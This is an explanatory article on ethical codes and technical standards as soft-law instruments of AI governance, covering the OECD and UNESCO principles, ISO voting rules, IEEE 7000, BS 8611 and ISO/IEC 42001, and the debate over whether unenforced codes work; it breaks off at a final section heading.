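# Ethical codes and technical standards as instruments of AI governance

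## What ethical codes and technical standards are

Ethical codes and technical standards are written rules about how people should design, build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Professional societies, companies, groups of states and specialised standards organisations write them. Courts and regulators generally do not enforce them directly, so lawyers class them as soft law, in contrast to the hard law of statutes and regulations.

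In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define soft law as any programme that creates substantial expectations which government cannot directly enforce. They found 634 AI programmes from 2001 to 2019 that fit this definition, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 or later. Public bodies created 36 per cent of the total, so soft law is a tool of governments as well as something industry offers in place of government.

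An ethical code is a written statement of values and duties that a profession, a company or a group of states adopts. A technical standard is a written set of requirements for a product, process or organisation that the members of a standards body have agreed on by consensus. Standards bodies are mostly private organisations. The ones that matter most for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE and, in Europe, CEN and CENELEC. Codes and standards differ mainly in how closely they specify conduct. A code might commit a company to fairness, while a standard would specify how to calculate a system's error rates for different groups of people and what to report.

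### Codes: professional, corporate and intergovernmental

Professional codes address individual practitioners. A University of Oxford guide traces these codes to a gap in power, because professionals have expertise and resources that clients and the public lack, and bad work can do serious harm. Most codes therefore contain commitments to competence, honesty and avoiding harm, along with a procedure for reporting violations.

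The best-known ethical code in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals whose council adopted the present version in June 2018. ACM (2018) makes the public good the paramount consideration and calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. It says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. Read literally, that covers most of today's large AI models. ACM also warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", since several principles may bear on one case and the practitioner has to weigh them. IEEE's code likewise calls on its members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018).

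Corporate codes cover a company's own products and staff. Google's 2018 AI principles, for example, originally listed applications that the company pledged not to pursue, including weapons. Frontier safety policies are a newer type of corporate code. In them, a company publishes rules for what it will do when its models reach dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company that writes a corporate code also interprets it and can change it at any time.

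Intergovernmental codes mainly address states, and reach companies largely through them. Ministers of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, drawing on the work of an expert group of more than 50 people. It contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and the labour market. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023 and the principles in 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions,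 including the European Union, endorse the principles.

The OECD calls its AI Principles the first intergovernmental standard on AI, but they are a code in both form and content, which shows how loosely people use the word "standard". Their duties are general and qualified. For instance, developers should provide plain information about the factors behind a decision "where feasible and useful", and the developers themselves initially judge when that is.

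UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, is much longer, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. States apply it "on a voluntary basis". Some of its provisions are more definite than anything in the OECD text. It states that nobody should use AI for social scoring (rating people by their general behaviour) or mass surveillance, and that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It acknowledges that its values and principles may conflict in practice, and calls for assessing such conflicts in context while respecting human rights.

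All 193 member states agreed to this. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that they included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. A voluntary text can win such broad support partly because signing it commits a government to so little. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that, nearly five years later, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told the agency's fourth global forum on AI ethics that it would explore how to turn ethical principles into practice.

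### Standards: process, management system and performance

A process standard sets out the steps for a piece of work. IEEE 7000, from 2021, has an engineering team identify the people a system will affect, find out what they value, and turn the results into design requirements. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its procedures. Under ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A performance standard covers what a product does or how to measure it. ISO/IEC 19795-10, for example, covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups in the error rates of biometric systems, such as face recognition.

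A company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 in full and still sell a poor product, because the standard sets no requirements for how well a particular product works. Certification to the standard is evidence that the company has procedures for noticing and dealing with problems.

### How a standards body makes a standard

Procedures vary between standards bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six broad stages in all of them. ISO's procedure is a useful example because ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI. ISO had 164 members in 2020, all of them national standards bodies, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*.

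A standard begins as a proposal. Its sponsor has to show that it is needed, for example by the market, and the committee votes on whether to take it up. A working group of experts then writes a working draft. When the group is satisfied, the text goes to the whole committee for comment as a committee draft. ISO's *stage codes*, the numbers it uses to track a project, include outcomes in which the committee rejects a proposal, returns it for clearer definition, sends a draft back to the working group or deletes the project. If the project continues, the text becomes a Draft International Standard, and national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on it. The final draft then goes to a two-month yes-or-no vote before publication.

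ISO approves a text if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, the national bodies that have signed up for active work on the subject, are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions do not count under the ISO directives. If thirty participating members vote twenty-one to nine and nobody else votes, the draft meets the first condition with 70 per cent support but fails the second because 30 per cent of the votes are negative. It then goes back to the committee with the opponents' technical reasons. Because a minority of just over a quarter can block a standard, drafters look for wording that such a minority can accept. Consensus in this setting means the absence of sustained opposition on important points and does not require unanimity.

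ISO standards commonly take about three years to develop, and Brookings concedes, in an essay that otherwise favors soft law, that standards are not always faster than legislation.

In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement that anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet, while "should" marks a recommendation. For example, a standard might state that a developer "shall" record the sources of its training data and "should" consult the people whom the system affects. A developer that kept the records but consulted nobody could truthfully claim to conform. A committee that cannot agree to require something can therefore recommend it instead by changing "shall" to "should". Ethical codes do not follow this convention. ACM introduces its principles with the words "A computing professional should", yet it treats violations as inconsistent with membership.

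### How a non-binding text gains force

An ethical code or technical standard has force only when someone publicly promises to follow it, buyers or certification schemes require it, a professional body disciplines members who violate it, or a law refers to it.

A government or company that publicly adopts a code gives others something to hold it to. The OECD describes its recommendations as political commitments that are not legally binding. It expects adherents to do their best to follow them, and one of its committees must report periodically on adherents' progress. A company that breaks its word risks embarrassment and the loss of customers or staff. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company for deceptive practices if its public statements mislead consumers. But many AI principles are too general for anyone to show that a government or company has broken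 them.

Buyers have more direct leverage. A hospital or ministry can refuse to deal with suppliers that do not follow a given standard, and once the requirement is in the contract, contract law obliges the supplier to comply. Funders can do the same. The University of Oxford guide notes that research councils generally make adherence to ethics protocols a condition of their grants. The buyer or funder then needs a way to check compliance. Any such check is called conformity assessment, whether the maker or an outside body carries it out. In certification, an independent body does the checking and issues a certificate. ISO leaves certification to separate firms.

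Brookings gives Wi-Fi as an example. IEEE developed the technical standard, and a separate body, the Wi-Fi Alliance, certifies products that meet agreed requirements for compatibility and security. Compatibility is easy to certify because owners will notice when a nonconforming router fails to connect, whereas an unfair hiring system can run undetected for years.

Professional societies can punish their members. Under ACM's enforcement procedure, an individual may file a complaint, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. If the chair of the ethics committee decides to take it further, an inquiry follows, and a member who rejects the proposed remedy can have a hearing. If ACM's full council hears the case, three-quarters of the council's members must approve any sanction. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM,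 to expulsion. An expelled programmer can still work, because the job doesn't require ACM membership, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising.

Law can give a code or standard more force than it has on its own. A regulation may name a standard and require compliance with it. The EU's 2024 AI Act instead uses harmonised standards, which are voluntary, but companies that follow them are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Legislators also borrow wording. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition, so a passage from a non-binding recommendation now helps determine which products fall under a binding regulation. UNESCO hopes its recommendation on AI ethics will be taken up in law, and asks states to take whatever legislative measures it may require. Even where no statute mentions a standard, a court may consult it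 when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

Most AI codes have had few mechanisms to enforce or implement them. In their count for Brookings, Gutierrez and Marchant found that only about 30 per cent of programmes publicly mentioned any such mechanism, even counting mild ones such as internal committees and indicators.

### From medical ethics to AI principles

Modern ethical codes owe a great deal to medicine. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors for their experiments on prisoners. Its 1947 judgment set out ten principles for research on human beings, known as the Nuremberg Code, the first of which requires voluntary consent. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki followed in 1964 and has been revised many times since. According to the University of Oxford guide, codes in medicine and elsewhere have often grown out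 of catastrophe or scandal. One of its examples is the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

Engineers' designs can endanger health, life and the environment. Brey (2022) explains in *Research Ethics Guidelines for the Engineering Sciences and Computer and Information Sciences* that the field traditionally dealt with those risks through technical standards and codes for individual engineers. In the classic example, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a steam boiler code in 1915 after a run of fatal explosions, and states and cities wrote it into their laws. Until recently, engineering and computer science had hardly any of the research ethics committees that, in medicine, examine a study's plan before it starts. Computing inherited the engineering model and changed little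 for a long time. The 2018 revision of the ACM code was the first since 1992, according to *ACM Code of Ethics* in Communications of the ACM.

A few sets of principles for AI and robotics appeared before 2016, and many more followed in quick succession. Some were meant to prevent problems before they arose. The Oxford guide suggests that an early British set, the EPSRC research council's Principles of Robotics, may have been an attempt to avoid the kind of public backlash that genetically modified crops had met in the United Kingdom.

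Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) identified 84 AI ethics documents, 88 per cent of which dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, intergovernmental organisations, professional societies, campaign groups and others, mostly in rich countries. The researchers grouped the ethical principles in these documents under eleven headings.

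| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Examples of terms under the heading |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, diversity, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
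| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appeared in every document, but each of the five most common appeared in more than half, and Jobin and colleagues described a global convergence around them. However, they also found that documents using the same word disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered, which issues and people it applied to, and how to put it into practice.

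The documents disagreed about what transparency, the most common of the eleven principles, required. Some called for the release of source code, others for information about a system's limitations or about investments in AI. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, some valued it for legal reasons or as a way to win trust, and a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies made most of the proposals for technical solutions. The documents rarely defined responsibility, and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. Some recommendations also conflicted. Larger and more diverse datasets, for example, might reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

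Part of the apparent agreement comes from the breadth of the headings. A text that promises explanations in non-technical terms and one that demands source code both count towards transparency. The collection also mixes policy reports and discussion papers with actual codes, and each document counts once regardless of its influence. The counts are best read as a record of which terms such documents were expected to use by 2019.

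People who have studied or worked with these instruments disagree about their worth. Defenders see codes and standards as practical tools that give engineers, managers and buyers something definite to work with before there is legislation. Sceptics say that without enforcement they are empty or even obstructive, because companies can use them to hold off regulation. Some object on philosophical grounds that ethics consists of judgement about particular cases, which nobody can write into a code. Others, many of them lawyers, think codes and standards can work, but only when the law sets their goals and attaches consequences to ignoring them.

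## The case for codes and standards as practical tools

Defenders of codes and standards as practical tools mostly concede that law is stronger. They argue that engineers and managers constantly make decisions that no statute covers, and that a good written procedure improves those decisions.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, chaired the IEEE working group on the transparency of autonomous systems. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, he argues that every standard embodies a principle, usually without stating it. A safety standard for care robots reflects the principle that products should not hurt people, and Wi-Fi reflects the principle that devices should work together. He defines an explicit ethical standard as one that addresses a stated ethical concern and is meant to remove the potential for harm, reduce it or at least draw attention to it. On this view,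 a standard about robots that deceive people extends work that standards bodies already do for toothbrushes and tap water. With so many sets of principles already published, he thought engineers next needed a way to put them into practice.

The legal argument for codes and standards is that they fill gaps left by legislatures. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI cuts across industries and government agencies, and that some of its risks, such as biased algorithms and technological unemployment, fall outside every agency's remit. The technology also changes faster than agencies can write rules, which lawyers call the pacing problem, and governments hesitate to burden an industry in which they compete with other countries. Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution that is "often the only game in town, at least initially". He is comparing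 it with having no rules at all, and a good statute might well do better. He expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time unless a disaster forced it. The EU adopted the AI Act five years later, which weakens the argument for the uses the Act covers. The argument still applies in countries without such a law and to the many systems on which the Act places few duties.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of soft ethics gives codes a role even after laws are passed. Floridi (2018) distinguishes hard ethics, which helps to shape the law and may condemn it, from soft ethics, which is what people ought to do over and above existing norms, without opposing or bypassing them. A tutoring company can obey every law on children's data and still have to decide whether its app should urge pupils to keep going at eleven at night. Floridi adds that an obligation has to be feasible, so soft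 ethics covers only what a company can actually do. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, see soft ethics as guidance for practitioners' daily work, though they find that broad principles have been hard to turn into such guidance. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, an analysis of the proposed AI Act, predicts that companies will continue to want voluntary audits that exceed the Act's requirements.

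Floridi's position depends on the law being a decent minimum. If a government orders a company to hand over dissidents' messages, only hard ethics can justify refusing, because soft ethics by definition applies only after the law has been obeyed.

### The arguments and what they assume

The first advantage Marchant gives for soft law is speed. An organisation can adopt or revise a code without going through a government's rule-making procedure, and several organisations can try different approaches at once. A company can rewrite its own principles faster than a legislature can pass a law, but a standards body is often no faster. IEEE began work on IEEE 7000 in 2016. According to IEEE Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group answered more than a thousand comments in three ballots, and IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. The process lasted five years,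 whereas the EU took about three to get the AI Act from the Commission's proposal to adoption.

Revision has been slow too. IEEE lists no active projects for the working group, so the 2021 text, which predates ChatGPT, is still the current version. BSI, the British standards body, took seven years to replace the first edition of its guide to robot ethics. A standard can be revised without legislation, but only if volunteers do the work.

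A better argument is that standards can work across borders. No state enacts them, so they aren't confined to one state's territory, and a Korean robot maker can follow a British guide. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 under a fast-track procedure in November 2022, and their edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), reproduces the IEEE text as an international standard. The argument assumes that people in different countries can agree on the substance. Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020), in *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, doubt that they can agree on values. They cite the G20, whose members, including China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019 but only "noted" the section on international cooperation. A process standard avoids some of this difficulty because it prescribes how a team should find out what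 people value without prescribing the values themselves.

Engineers tend to stress the technical detail that standards can provide. A legislature can require a care robot to be transparent, but somebody has to work out what that means for each person who deals with it. In Winfield's example, an elderly user needs to be able to ask the robot why it just did something and get a plain answer. An accident investigator needs a log of what happened before the accident, and a safety certifier needs test results. Winfield's working group set out to define levels of transparency for each audience, and this work led to IEEE 7001. The assumption is that experts who know enough to write these details will do so in the public's interest. Lewis and colleagues warn that a few companies hold most of the capability in AI and could skew the consensus.

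Standards also give people a common vocabulary. When a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that one company built on another company's model, all three need to mean the same thing by "risk" and "impact". Lewis and colleagues expect less ambiguity to help everyone along such a chain understand and manage the risks. This works only if people adopt the definitions along with the words, and the ethical principles that Jobin and colleagues collected show how easily documents can use the same word with different meanings.

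A code can support an employee who objects to an order. If a manager tells an engineer to release an untested system, she can object that this violates her profession's code, which the manager cannot dismiss as a personal scruple. Winfield expects members of societies such as ACM and IEEE to press their employers to adopt ethical standards for this kind of reason. But although ACM can expel members who break its code, it has no power over a company that fires a member for following it. The code therefore helps the engineer only if her employer cares about losing staff or reputation, or if employment law protects her.

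These advantages matter only if companies follow the codes and standards, and Marchant calls unenforceability the Achilles' heel of soft law. He proposes indirect enforcement, noting that some insurers required risk management programmes before they would cover companies working with nanotechnology. He suggests insurers could do the same for AI, and scientific journals could require compliance with good practice before they publish. Winfield adds that licensing authorities can require a system to meet a safety-related standard before they let anyone operate it. Each of these methods depends on an organisation that has leverage and chooses to use it.

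### IEEE 7000 step by step

IEEE 7000-2021 is an example of a practical tool for ethics. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains its method. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Till Winkler was a member. In this method, a "Value Lead" who knows both moral philosophy and system design guides the team through the process but does not take sole charge of ethics.

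Suppose a company wants to build a robot for elderly people who live alone. The robot would remind its user to take her medicine and call for help if she fell, and it would have a camera.

The team first writes a concept of operations, which describes what the system will do, where, and with which other systems. For the robot, this would cover the user's home, the call centre that receives alarms and the cloud service that stores video. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, recommend including at least the immediate partners in the ethical analysis, because users will blame the product if a partner leaks their data. A telemedicine start-up that tried the method had to look for an unusually open cloud provider, because most offer a standard service that customers have little influence over.

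The team identifies both direct stakeholders, who use or buy the system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely use it but are affected by it. The robot's user and her care workers are direct stakeholders, while the visitors its camera will film are indirect ones. The telemedicine project named 20 stakeholders, including students who might want a sick note on exam day and young doctors not yet well known enough to earn a good rating. The team then brings in representatives of these groups, including critics.

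**Eliciting values.** The representatives and the team answer three questions, each of which comes from a moral theory:

- Utilitarianism: which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for good or ill, if people used it at scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to the character of the people it affects in the long term?
- Duty ethics: which principles do team members consider so important that they want society to preserve them, and would the system affect those?

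The standard encourages a further question where the local culture has its own ethical tradition. For the care robot, people might answer the first question with safety and the loss of privacy, the second by asking whether the user's daughter will get used to visiting less, and the third with a conviction that nobody should film a person undressing without her knowledge. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average, and students who analysed the telemedicine platform found 54 distinct ways it could violate values and 63 ways it could promote them.

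The team groups these answers under core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that make up each one. It then checks the groups against law and philosophy, because stakeholders usually leave something out. Spiekermann and Winkler do not want teams to begin with a ready-made list of principles. In an exercise in Vienna, students analysed a system for tracking older customers' locations in a fashion shop. Those who had read such a list identified privacy as the main ethical issue. Others skipped the list and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and would give up location data for it.

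**Ranking values.** Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values using seven criteria. They consider, for instance, existing ethical guidelines, whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also take the law into account at this stage, so privacy might move back above helpfulness in the fashion shop.

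The criteria help to structure disagreements between stakeholders but do not resolve them. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an attempt to use them for a system that monitors factory workers. A worker wanted to be able to withdraw consent at any time, while a manager wanted to hold employees accountable for accidents. The researchers started from the criteria but left it to future work to develop a process for helping stakeholders prioritise values.

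The team writes an ethical value requirement, which may be technical or organisational, for each pair of a core value and a quality. For the care robot, one requirement would concern staffing at the call centre, because an alarm is useless if nobody answers it. Where possible, a requirement includes a testable threshold.

**Tracing requirements into design.** For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it. Each such threat calls for a control, meaning a feature or measure that counters the threat. In high-risk cases the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and documents whatever risk remains. All of this goes into a numbered Value Register, so that anyone with access can follow a design feature back to the value behind it. For the care robot, one chain in the register might look like this:

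| Entry | Care robot |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | The user controls when the robot can see her |
| Ethical value requirement | She can switch the camera off at any time without help, and can tell whether it is on |
| Test | Of 20 people of similar age and mobility, at least 19 switch it off unaided within ten seconds and can say from three metres away whether it is on |
| Threat | A remote operator or a software update turns the camera back on |
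| Control | A mechanical shutter that only someone in the room can open |

The shutter creates a new problem, because a robot that cannot see will not notice a fall. The team might add a motion sensor that records no images, or accept the risk and document it, depending on how it ranked safety and privacy. The team also chose the numbers in the test. If it had asked for only 12 successes out of 20, the requirement would still be testable but much less demanding.

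Most of the evidence on IEEE 7000 concerns eliciting values. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) had 71 information systems students plan a smart teddy bear, an app for bicycle couriers or a telemedicine system. The students first drew up an ordinary product roadmap based on technology, competitors and users' presumed needs. After six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they planned the same product again using the theories. The second exercise yielded more than three times as many ideas about values, and the ideas were more varied and original. The researchers counted a repeated idea only the first time it appeared, which worked against the ethical method. But in the second exercise the students were told to look for harms, benefits, virtues and principles, so they were bound to find more of them. Nobody built the products, so the study cannot show that the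 extra ideas would have made them better.

Companies that adopt the method have to change a good deal. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that it meant an "80–85% change" in how to design a system, and that he would definitely use it again. In the telemedicine case, the team applied the method after managers had fixed the business purpose, and they were then reluctant to change it. Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge that a company may have to give up preferred suppliers who will not open their systems to inspection, and that not every investor will pay for this. Their evidence comes from a handful of projects by people close to the standard, so it shows that teams can carry out the process but gives little indication of how many companies would.

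### BS 8611 and ISO/IEC 42001

BS 8611, BSI's guide to the ethical design of robots, is less demanding. Winfield thinks the first edition, from April 2016, was almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. The current edition is *Robots and robotic devices* (2023). It adapts a method safety engineers already know, in which a designer identifies hazards, assesses the risk from each one, reduces it and checks that the measure worked.

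BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* is new in treating psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones, over the robot's whole life. The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards and risks under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal ones included deception, addiction and loss of employment. A designer of the care robot would find deception on the list and might ask whether a lonely user will come to believe that the robot is fond of her. The designer might then make its speech less affectionate and interview users after a month to find out what they believe.

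A small company can start on BS 8611 without recruiting a philosopher or assembling stakeholders. Its weakness, which Spiekermann and Winkler see in any list, is that designers may look for what is on it and miss what is specific to their own product. The two standards therefore complement each other fairly well. However, BS 8611 is guidance, so a company can read it and change nothing without breaking any requirement.

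ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the whole organisation and contains requirements that an auditor can check. It has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, based on a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes two specific requirements beyond the general risk assessment: the organisation must establish its role, for instance as a provider or customer of AI, and it must assess the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. An annex lists controls in areas such as responsibilities, data, transparency and relations with suppliers, according to *LAAF* (2026).

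For the maker of the care robot, this would mean a named person responsible for the robot's risks, an impact assessment on file, a complaints procedure and a date for reviewing these arrangements. Two companion documents, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, help with this work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that they offer only guidance and that no company can be certified for following them.

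A company can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits. The auditor examines procedures, so a certificate does not show that any particular product is safe, lawful or fair. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this limit is acknowledged even in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certification bodies. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 contains no technical classification of the ways AI fails and no method for scoring the risk of a given system. A certificate also does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. Buyers also need to read the scope on the certificate, since a company decides which of its activities the management system covers.

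For evaluating a single product, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) instead recommends the AI Assessment Catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It resembles a long questionnaire that takes an assessor through one system's technical properties. A hospital choosing a care robot would learn more about the robot from a completed catalogue than from its maker's certificate, which is more informative about the maker's practices.

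Few studies have examined ISO/IEC 42001 in use, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, applied the standard to an AI assistant for its staff. The company first compared the requirements with its existing management systems, especially the one for information security, and reused what it could. A company with working procedures for security or quality does not have to start again, which is the practical appeal of the standard's familiar structure. *CORTEX* cites two studies, from 2024 and 2025, that report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations in health care and logistics adopted the standard. These benefits to the organisations do not show whether patients or workers suffered fewer harms.

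### Good procedures and harmful products

The main objection to all these tools is that a company can follow a process perfectly and still produce something harmful. IEEE acknowledges this in a notice at the front of IEEE 7000, warning users that its standards do not guarantee safety, security or health.

The care robot could fail in several ways despite a complete register. The team may never have spoken to anyone with dementia, who would forget what the shutter is for. It may have set a threshold that is easy to meet. The user's family may stop visiting because the robot makes them feel she is well cared for, and she may end up lonelier than before, a risk the team foresaw but ranked low. The robot may also change after its release. Such harms appear during deployment, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) finds that the IEEE 7000 series deals with data and training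 but only partly with deployment and monitoring.

Defenders reasonably reply that a performance standard would not have caught most of these failures either. To write a performance test, a committee has to know how people will use the product and which harm to measure. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, note that performance standards assume known environments, whereas engineers can apply process standards when conditions are uncertain or changing fast. A committee could easily write a test for how quickly the robot reports a fall, but it would struggle to write one for whether the robot leaves its user lonelier. The best available safeguard against loneliness may be to require the designers to ask her family.

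The register is also useful after a failure. If it shows that the team considered people with dementia and left them out to save money, an investigator can establish who made that decision. Without a register, the company can more plausibly say that nobody thought of these people. This helps only if the investigator can see the register, which the company may prefer to keep private.

The objection refutes the claim that a conforming product is an ethical one, which careful defenders do not make, but not the more modest claim that teams which follow such a process will notice and prevent some harms they would otherwise have missed. Whether they do so often enough to justify the cost is an empirical question, and the student experiment tested only whether they notice harms.

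Mökander and Axente want audits to examine a system's actual effects as well as check the process. They also want continuous monitoring of systems that go on learning after release, and auditors who are independent of the managers whose work they check. They concede that indirect effects, such as those that build up over many years, are hard to measure. In such an audit of the care robot, someone from outside the product team would go back to users' homes after a year and ask, among other things, how often the family visits. Mökander and Axente present these audits as voluntary but also recommend that policymakers create an independent body to oversee them.

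## The case that codes without enforcement are empty or obstructive

Critics of unenforced codes make two accusations. One is that the codes do nothing, because companies publish them and engineers carry on as before. The other is that they do harm, because legislators who see an industry governing itself put off binding law. Both could be true, since a code that no engineer reads may still reassure a minister, but testing the first requires evidence from inside companies and testing the second requires evidence from parliaments. The popular term "ethics washing", modelled on greenwashing, makes the two accusations easy to confuse because it covers both companies that use ethical statements to look responsible without changing their conduct and companies that use them to avoid regulation.

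### The comparison with medicine

Many AI codes contain principles that closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that such principles will not shape how AI developers work as they have shaped how doctors work, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: common aims and duties to the patient, a professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2019.

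Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies whose managers owe their duties to shareholders, and the people a system affects, such as job applicants whom a screening program rejects, may not be its customers. Mittelstadt concludes that ethical decisions are cooperative in medicine but competitive in AI. This is still largely true. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders, not users the company harms, can sue to enforce that balance.

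Medicine's long history has given it detailed norms. The American Medical Association's first code, adopted in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later revisions gave more weight to patients' autonomy, and the current code covers a wide range of specific practices and technologies. Mittelstadt finds the ACM and IEEE codes short and theoretical by comparison. He also notes that developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their decisions affected people, whereas doctors often see the results of theirs. Some customs have formed since he wrote, and leading companies now commonly publish test results with major new models. But AI development still has no equivalent of medicine's disciplinary record, in which a recognised body has ruled in case after case that a particular practice fell below the standard.

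The lack of methods is less plain than it was in 2019. Researchers had then studied ways of building values into design mainly in universities, and these methods could bring values into a discussion but could not show how far the finished product reflected them. IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 came later. However, Mittelstadt's complaint was about *proven* methods, and the evidence for IEEE 7000 is still thin. He also argues that general agreement that AI should be fair does not justify the specific requirement a team derives from it. The team has to defend each step separately, whatever standard it follows.

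Accountability has changed most, at least in Europe. Doctors answer to the courts and to medical boards, but when Mittelstadt wrote, AI developers faced little comparable accountability outside areas such as data protection. The AI Act now allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious violations, although in 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, still observes that "There is no legal demand to be ethical". That is true of ethics in general, but European law now requires some of the specific things that codes used to recommend.

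Individual developers remain largely outside such rules. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022), in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that programmers need no licence in Brazil and many other countries, which leaves nobody to hold to professional standards. Mittelstadt suggested first licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police face recognition. Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, examine a much broader proposal by Quebec's government, Bill 29 of 2019, which would have extended the licensing rules for engineers to computer systems "derived from engineering principles". A coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI lobbied against the licence and proposed certification for "critical software" instead. Delacroix and Wagner support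 licensing but agree that the bill went too far, because it could have covered almost any computing system. They would start with a few high-risk uses, such as data-intensive political campaigning.

Medicine did not always have strong accountability either. Under a British legal test from 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice in question, even if the judge disagrees. According to Delacroix and Wagner, until 1995 the General Medical Council's guidance mainly described misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration. It then began to set out what good practice is. The courts have also become less deferential to doctors, for example about which risks they must disclose. This history suggests that a weak code can be an early stage of a strong system. But even when the courts were most deferential, the Council could remove a doctor from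 the register, and AI development has nothing similar.

Mittelstadt's conclusion is narrower than that of many critics who cite him. He accepts that principles can focus public debate and make developers aware of problems. He also says that AI ethics could count as a success if it led to a legal framework with clear duties towards users. The AI Act only partly meets that condition, since it gives companies many duties but does not require them to put users' interests first.

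### Whether guidelines are useless

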